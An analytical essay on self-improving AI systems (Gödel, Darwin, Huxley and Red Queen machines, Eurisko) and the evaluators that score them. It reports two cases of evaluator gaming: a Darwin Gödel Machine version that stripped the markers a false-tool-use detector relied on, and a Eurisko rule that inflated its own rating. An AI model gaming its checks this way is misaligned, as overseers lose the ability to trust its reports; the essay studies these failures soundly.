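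This is part of their larger argument that human-level general intelligence is impossible for machines. They say that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour is *non-ergodic*, which means we can't use averages to predict what will happen in a single case over time. They illustrate the term with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round.

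The gamble is non-ergodic but easy to model, so non-ergodicity alone can't make something impossible for a computer to handle. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is much simpler than real complex systems, so their conclusion also depends on the claim that human situations contain too few recurring patterns for a machine to learn from. That claim seems too strong, since people also rely on past experience to deal with new situations. A nurse who has calmed hundreds of frightened patients is usually better prepared for the next one.

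The narrower point about fixed benchmarks is sound, but it applies to people too. A driving test can't prove that someone will drive safely on a road that hasn't been built yet. We still treat it as evidence, and we would trust a driver more if they had passed on many unfamiliar roads. Similarly, if a system keeps doing well on new kinds of tasks, we have more reason to expect it to adapt. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that models are still improving on tests that resist contamination, although the gains are smaller, and that the failures of benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

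They also predict that machines will fail tests that stay secret, change constantly and are hard to optimise for. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is some evidence against this, though not decisive, since practice on similar games may explain part of the rise.

A developer can check whether the newer of two versions keeps its lead on different tasks without settling whether machines can have general intelligence. If the newer version leads by ten points on the old benchmark but by only two on equally difficult tasks written after both versions were finished, most of its apparent improvement was probably specific to the old benchmark.

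## When a system selects its own changes

A program can also choose between versions of itself. It proposes a change to its own code, scores the result, keeps or discards it, and repeats. One such program, described below, produced 80 versions in about two weeks. A mistake in the criterion matters more here than in a single decision, because a wrongly kept version may write the next one.

### Changes that come with a proof

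The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest loop of this kind in 2003. His Gödel machine, described in *Goedel Machines*, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

According to *2006* (2007), an overview of the history of AI, the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its software, whatever its designer knows about its surroundings, and its goal. The goal is a *utility function*, a formula that gives each possible outcome a number. A part of the program called the proof searcher works through possible proofs and rewrites until it proves that one rewrite will increase utility. The rewrite can change anything, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber shows that every rewrite the machine accepts is the best possible one for that utility function, within the limits of what can be proved.

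A proof removes the problems of luck and faulty tests, but someone has to write the utility function before the machine starts, and Schmidhuber lets the user choose any function. Suppose a Gödel machine could prove that a rewrite would turn version A from the four-skill example into version B. It would accept the rewrite if its utility function were the arithmetic mean of the four scores, because B has the higher mean, but it would keep A if the function were the geometric mean. Both decisions would be logically correct, so the machine can't discover a general criterion through proofs and needs to be given one at the start.

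Proving that a change will help is also impractical. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a programming system. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the system in another, and no known proof would show in advance whether it will help.

### Testing instead of proving

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with an experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, which is a language model together with software for reading, editing and running programs. The model stays the same throughout, and only the software around it changes. Each round has four steps:

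1. The machine picks a version from an archive of earlier ones. A high score makes a version more likely to be picked, and having many offspring already makes it less likely.
2. That version studies the records of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new version.
4. The new version takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

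The fourth step is more lenient than a rule that keeps only improvements, which would have discarded two ancestors of the best version on SWE-bench Verified because they scored lower than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they removed the archive and always built on the latest working version. Results were also worse when the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, wrote all the changes.

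Each main run used either SWE-bench Verified or Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues then tested the best version from each run on the benchmark that run had not used.

| Test | First version | Best from the SWE-bench run | Best from the Polyglot run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% | 30.7% |

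The researchers take the gains in both directions as evidence of general skill. The version from the SWE-bench run supports this well, since it did almost as well on Polyglot as the version that had evolved there. The evidence in the other direction is much weaker, because the version from the Polyglot run gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the version that had evolved on it. If they used 200 tasks, their largest SWE-bench sample, the 4.5-point gain amounts to nine tasks and could be luck.

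The improvements also worked with other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model used in the run, the first version solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best version solved 59.5%. This makes sense given what the machine had added, such as the ability to view part of a file instead of all of it, or to make several attempts and choose the best. These additions should help with most programming, but they don't show whether the machine could improve at skills other than programming.

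Some of the measured gain came from selection. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, it rose 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%. We should expect the gain to shrink like this when a program picks the highest of many noisy scores.

The machine has also gamed a check. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind it, described an experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version removed the markers that the detector relied on, so the detector found fewer false claims even though the problem remained.

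### Judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin machine relies on the stated assumption that a high coding score is a sign of skill at self-improvement, because an agent rewriting its own software is doing a coding task. But an agent could be good at fixing other people's programs and poor at choosing what to change in its own.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores a version by its *clade*, meaning the version and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper that reviews such systems, calls the score clade-level metaproductivity. The formula is simply

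successes ÷ (successes + failures),

counted over the whole clade. Suppose versions A and B have each taken 100 tests and produced two offspring, which have also taken 100 tests each.

| | Own successes | First offspring | Second offspring | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55% |
| Version B | 50 | 65 | 70 | 62% |

A is the better programmer, but B's changes have led to better programmers, so the Huxley machine is more likely to build on B. It chooses partly at random, so it may still build on a promising version that has few descendants.

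A theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true clade score of every version could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine without searching for proofs. No program can have this access, because the true score depends on descendants that don't exist yet. It can only estimate the score from the descendants it has already built. The theorem also requires a fixed criterion, so it doesn't help anyone decide what the descendants should be good at.

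### Replacing the evaluator during the search

A system can select its own changes only if something scores the new versions. Tests can score code, but no equivalent test can score a research paper. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* by improving the evaluator along with the system it evaluates. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because the species around them do too.

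For writing papers, the method works like this:

1. The program chooses one AI reviewer and leaves it unchanged for a period called an *epoch*.
2. It creates new versions of its own code and has them write papers. The reviewer accepts or rejects each paper. As in the Huxley machine, the program chooses which version to build on by its clade score.
3. At the same time, it develops rival reviewers and tests them on the *anchor*, a fixed set of papers with known decisions.
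4. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the best cautious score on the anchor takes over. The current reviewer stays if there is a tie.
5. If the reviewer changes, the program erases every result that depended on the old one. It retests earlier versions only when it needs to.

The cautious score is a low estimate of a reviewer's accuracy. For a reviewer with S correct decisions and F wrong ones, it is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how likely each possible accuracy is given those results. A current reviewer that got 75 of 100 papers right would have a cautious score of about 67%. It would keep its place against a rival that got 8 of 10 right, which would score about 53%. A rival that got 80 of 100 right would score about 73% and replace it, although a difference of five papers could easily be luck.

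The fifth step prevents the program from mixing two standards. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 60% of one writer's papers, and a stricter new reviewer accepts 35% of another's. The first writer looks better, but the new reviewer might have accepted only 25% of the first writer's papers. In a test where Iacob and colleagues kept the old results, changing the reviewer hardly altered the ranking of versions.

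To limit retesting, the program allows replacements only at checkpoints, and the gap between checkpoints keeps doubling. With 1,000 evaluations and checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would have to repeat at most 1,023 results, compared with about 500,000 if it repeated everything after each evaluation.

### Papers, proofs and programs

Iacob and colleagues compared their writers with one from a Huxley-style search that used a fixed reviewer. Four AI reviewers judged papers from each writer. The percentages are the shares of papers each reviewer accepted. Search usage is in millions of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models process.

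| Writer | Search cost | Sakana reviewer | Darwin-style reviewer | Huxley-style reviewer | Red Queen reviewer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-reviewer search | 42.5 | 1% | 12% | 64% | 10% | 21.8% |
| Red Queen, similar cost | 44.6 | 2% | 43% | 81% | 29% | 38.8% |
| Red Queen, best found | 221.8 | 5% | 40% | 86% | 31% | 40.5% |

Without the Red Queen writers' own reviewer, the means are still 25.7%, 42.0% and 43.7%, so their lead doesn't come only from that reviewer's scores. The longer search added little, since the 1.7-point difference between the two Red Queen writers is well within the margin of error.

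The table is much weaker evidence of whether the papers are good. The Sakana reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and the Huxley-style reviewer accepted 86%, so at least one of them was badly wrong about how many deserved acceptance. All four reviewers are AIs and may share preferences, and no human reviewed the papers.

Proof writing went less well. Three AI graders marked proofs of Olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The best Red Queen system had the highest average mark, 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by hand. But only 48.3% of the Red Queen system's grades were full marks, compared with 55.0% for the hand-designed system.

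Neither lead is secure. The percentages are consistent with 60 grades per system, so the difference in full marks would be four grades. The Red Queen system leads in average marks only when its own grader is included. Without that grader, it averages 4.03 against 4.08. The two systems seem about equally good, which is still a respectable result for an automatic search, since experts had put many special rules into the hand-built system.

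The loop succeeded most clearly in programming, where reliable tests already existed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the best Red Queen agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tests, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from the fixed-evaluator search. The Red Queen search had used an AI code reviewer's judgments as well as the tests. The scores are consistent with a set of 56 tasks, in which case the lead would be four tasks, so this result also needs repeating on a larger set.

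### What the fixed anchor cannot measure

In a blog post about the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues admit that the anchor limits the evaluator to what the fixed examples can measure. Each paper in the anchor has one label, accepted or rejected. Suppose two reviewers get every label right, but one can also recognise a paper that will start a new field. Both get the same score on the anchor, so the program cannot use that score to select the better reviewer.

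The anchor papers also have human authors, but the reviewer has to judge papers written by AI systems. An AI system may make mistakes that human authors rarely make, such as describing an experiment that never took place. A reviewer could judge the anchor papers very well and still miss all of these mistakes.

For example, Iacob and colleagues found that the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To correct this, they collected the AI papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions.

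This is a clever use of the loop, but equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI papers were as good as the others, since a good reviewer should accept better papers more often. The method also counts every AI paper in the collection as a mistake, although nobody had checked whether any deserved acceptance.

The new reviewer was also strict. It accepted 32% of the papers in a set where it should have accepted 50%. Its accuracy was 80%, so out of every 100 papers it wrongly accepted about one and wrongly rejected about 19. A writer that improves under this reviewer may learn to avoid visible faults more than to try anything unusual.

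The same approach could extend to other skills, but each would need its own anchor. For condolence letters, someone would first have to collect letters and find out how the recipients felt about them. The program could then search for a better judge of such letters, but the standard would still come from people.

### Does testing a successor ever end?

People argued about such loops long before anyone could run these experiments. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could change its own *heuristics*, the rules of thumb it used to solve problems. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that an earlier program of his had failed because it couldn't find powerful new heuristics for the fields it discovered, so he made heuristics another subject for Eurisko to explore.

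Lenat's program Eurisko reportedly became champion at a war game and designed good circuits, but these achievements are uncertain. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Lenat had never released the code and that apparently nobody had confirmed his results. A later comment on the post says the code for his earlier program, and possibly for Eurisko, has since turned up in public archives. Lenat's account includes an early case of a system gaming its own evaluator, in which one rule raised its own rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. The rules could edit any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat put a small part of the program where they couldn't change it. The Red Queen machine likewise keeps its scoring software out of reach of the agents it scores.

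A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a program could not properly test its own successors. Suppose version 1 builds version 2 and tests it in a safe environment. The most important thing to test is whether version 2 can build a good version 3. But a good version 3 is one that can build a good version 4, and so on without end.

Another commenter replied that the chain can stop early because abilities are correlated. Version 1 can give version 2 other programming problems that are hard for version 1 to solve but easy for it to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is easy. If version 2 solves many of these problems, it is probably also better at writing a successor.

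The experiments support parts of both arguments. The Darwin machine did what the second commenter proposed and kept finding better versions for 80 rounds. Improvements also spread between related jobs in the Red Queen experiments, where 83% of the accepted code changes on DeepSWE and 90% on Polyglot affected software the programmer and reviewer shared.

But the first commenter was right to doubt that a test of ordinary tasks measures the ability to build successors. Iacob and colleagues state that a version's own success rate poorly predicts how well its descendants will do, which is why their machine and the Huxley machine use clade scores. Clade scores also make the endless chain less of an obstacle than it seems, because a program can build some descendants, test them and stop. The results won't show how the hundredth generation would turn out, but they are better evidence than the parent's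 score alone.

The first commenter also objected that whether a change is an improvement depends on the world as well as on the program, which the experiments mostly don't address. A program can prove that a faster index search gives the same results as the old one, but it can't tell from its own code whether people will find a new screen layout easy to use. The other commenter answered that an AI is allowed to learn from its surroundings. That is true, and a program could test the layout on 200 people. But an experiment on comforting the bereaved would be slow and perhaps cruel, and the reply about problems that are hard to solve but easy to check doesn't apply there.

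### From proof checkers to self-assessment

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu found the same dependence on evaluators throughout the field. They rank evaluators by how trustworthy they are. *Formal verifiers*, such as programs that check every step of a proof, rank highest, and a model's opinion of its own answer, without outside evidence, ranks lowest. The survey also covers trained reward models, AI judges and rubrics.

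Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has worked best where a program can check the answers. Systems that train on their own answers do well in mathematics and programming, and less well elsewhere. In a study of nine models and seven language pairs, models that revised their own literary translations mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently. A loop that relied on such revisions could make translations more and more elegant while leaving many of the same mistakes.

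This pattern is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the evaluators, because mathematics and programming also have plenty of training material and clearly defined tasks. One could separate these influences by training the same model on the same proofs twice, once with a formal verifier and once with an AI judge. The survey also covers only part of the most advanced work, because companies choose what to publish.

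A high rank doesn't mean that an evaluator covers much, either. A proof checker is extremely reliable at determining whether a proof is correct, but it can't help decide whether the theorem was worth proving. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes finding accepted solutions more often from widening the range of tasks that the evaluator can accept. Lu tested this in 36,864 paired runs of a program that repairs other programs. When the program was shown an example of where its last attempt failed, it needed fewer checks but could still complete only the same tasks. It completed a new one only after its permissions changed.

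The same could happen to an agent that improves by passing software tests. Its success rate might rise from 60% to 95% without any reward for writing a kind letter, because software tests don't measure that skill.

AI systems can write new evaluators, which might extend such loops to more tasks. *Veritas* (2026) introduces a harness in which a model writes programs that check other agents' work. On one benchmark, the programs' verdicts scored 0.79 for agreement with the official ones, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven simpler harnesses using the same model. When the programs were wrong, they had mostly rejected correct work. In a loop, this is usually safer than accepting bad work, since a rejected improvement may come up again. But if the checker always rejects one unusual kind of solution, the system will never learn to use it.

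Someone also has to check the new evaluators. *VeriEvolve* (2026) looks at several systems that revise their own evaluators, including the Red Queen machine, and finds that each still relies on something outside the loop, which may be a benchmark, a formal verifier, a set of known answers or human judgement. *VeriEvolve* presents another such system, which builds evaluators without seeing the benchmark's checker but then uses that checker to decide which to keep.

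### What people still decide

Chen and colleagues also sort systems by who approves the changes. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic score selects the changes while people check the results and decide what to release. In a fully closed loop, no person reviews the changes, checks the results or decides what to release. Nearly all the research they found belongs to the second group.

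The companies building the largest models seem to be moving in the same direction, though people still set the goals. In an essay that the survey discusses, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. People still had to choose which research problems mattered.

Suppose a company tracked how quickly this was changing by asking its own models to rate how much of its research AI led. If the share rose from 5% to 30% in six months, the result would have the weakness the survey associates with self-assessment. A model might give too much credit to work by a similar model, or miss the conversations in which a researcher had already settled the important questions.

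Such errors probably wouldn't explain the whole increase if the same model rated both months in the same way, because it would make similar mistakes each time. A change of rater would be more serious. If the newer rater would have put the first month's share at 25%, most of the apparent rise would come from the change of rater. The company could check this by having one model rate both months again and asking uninvolved researchers to rate a random sample of the same projects.

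Even an accurate figure would show only who led the work, not whether it made the systems better. Chen and colleagues divide setting research directions into judging whether an idea has worked and deciding what deserves evaluation. Better evaluators can help only with the judging.
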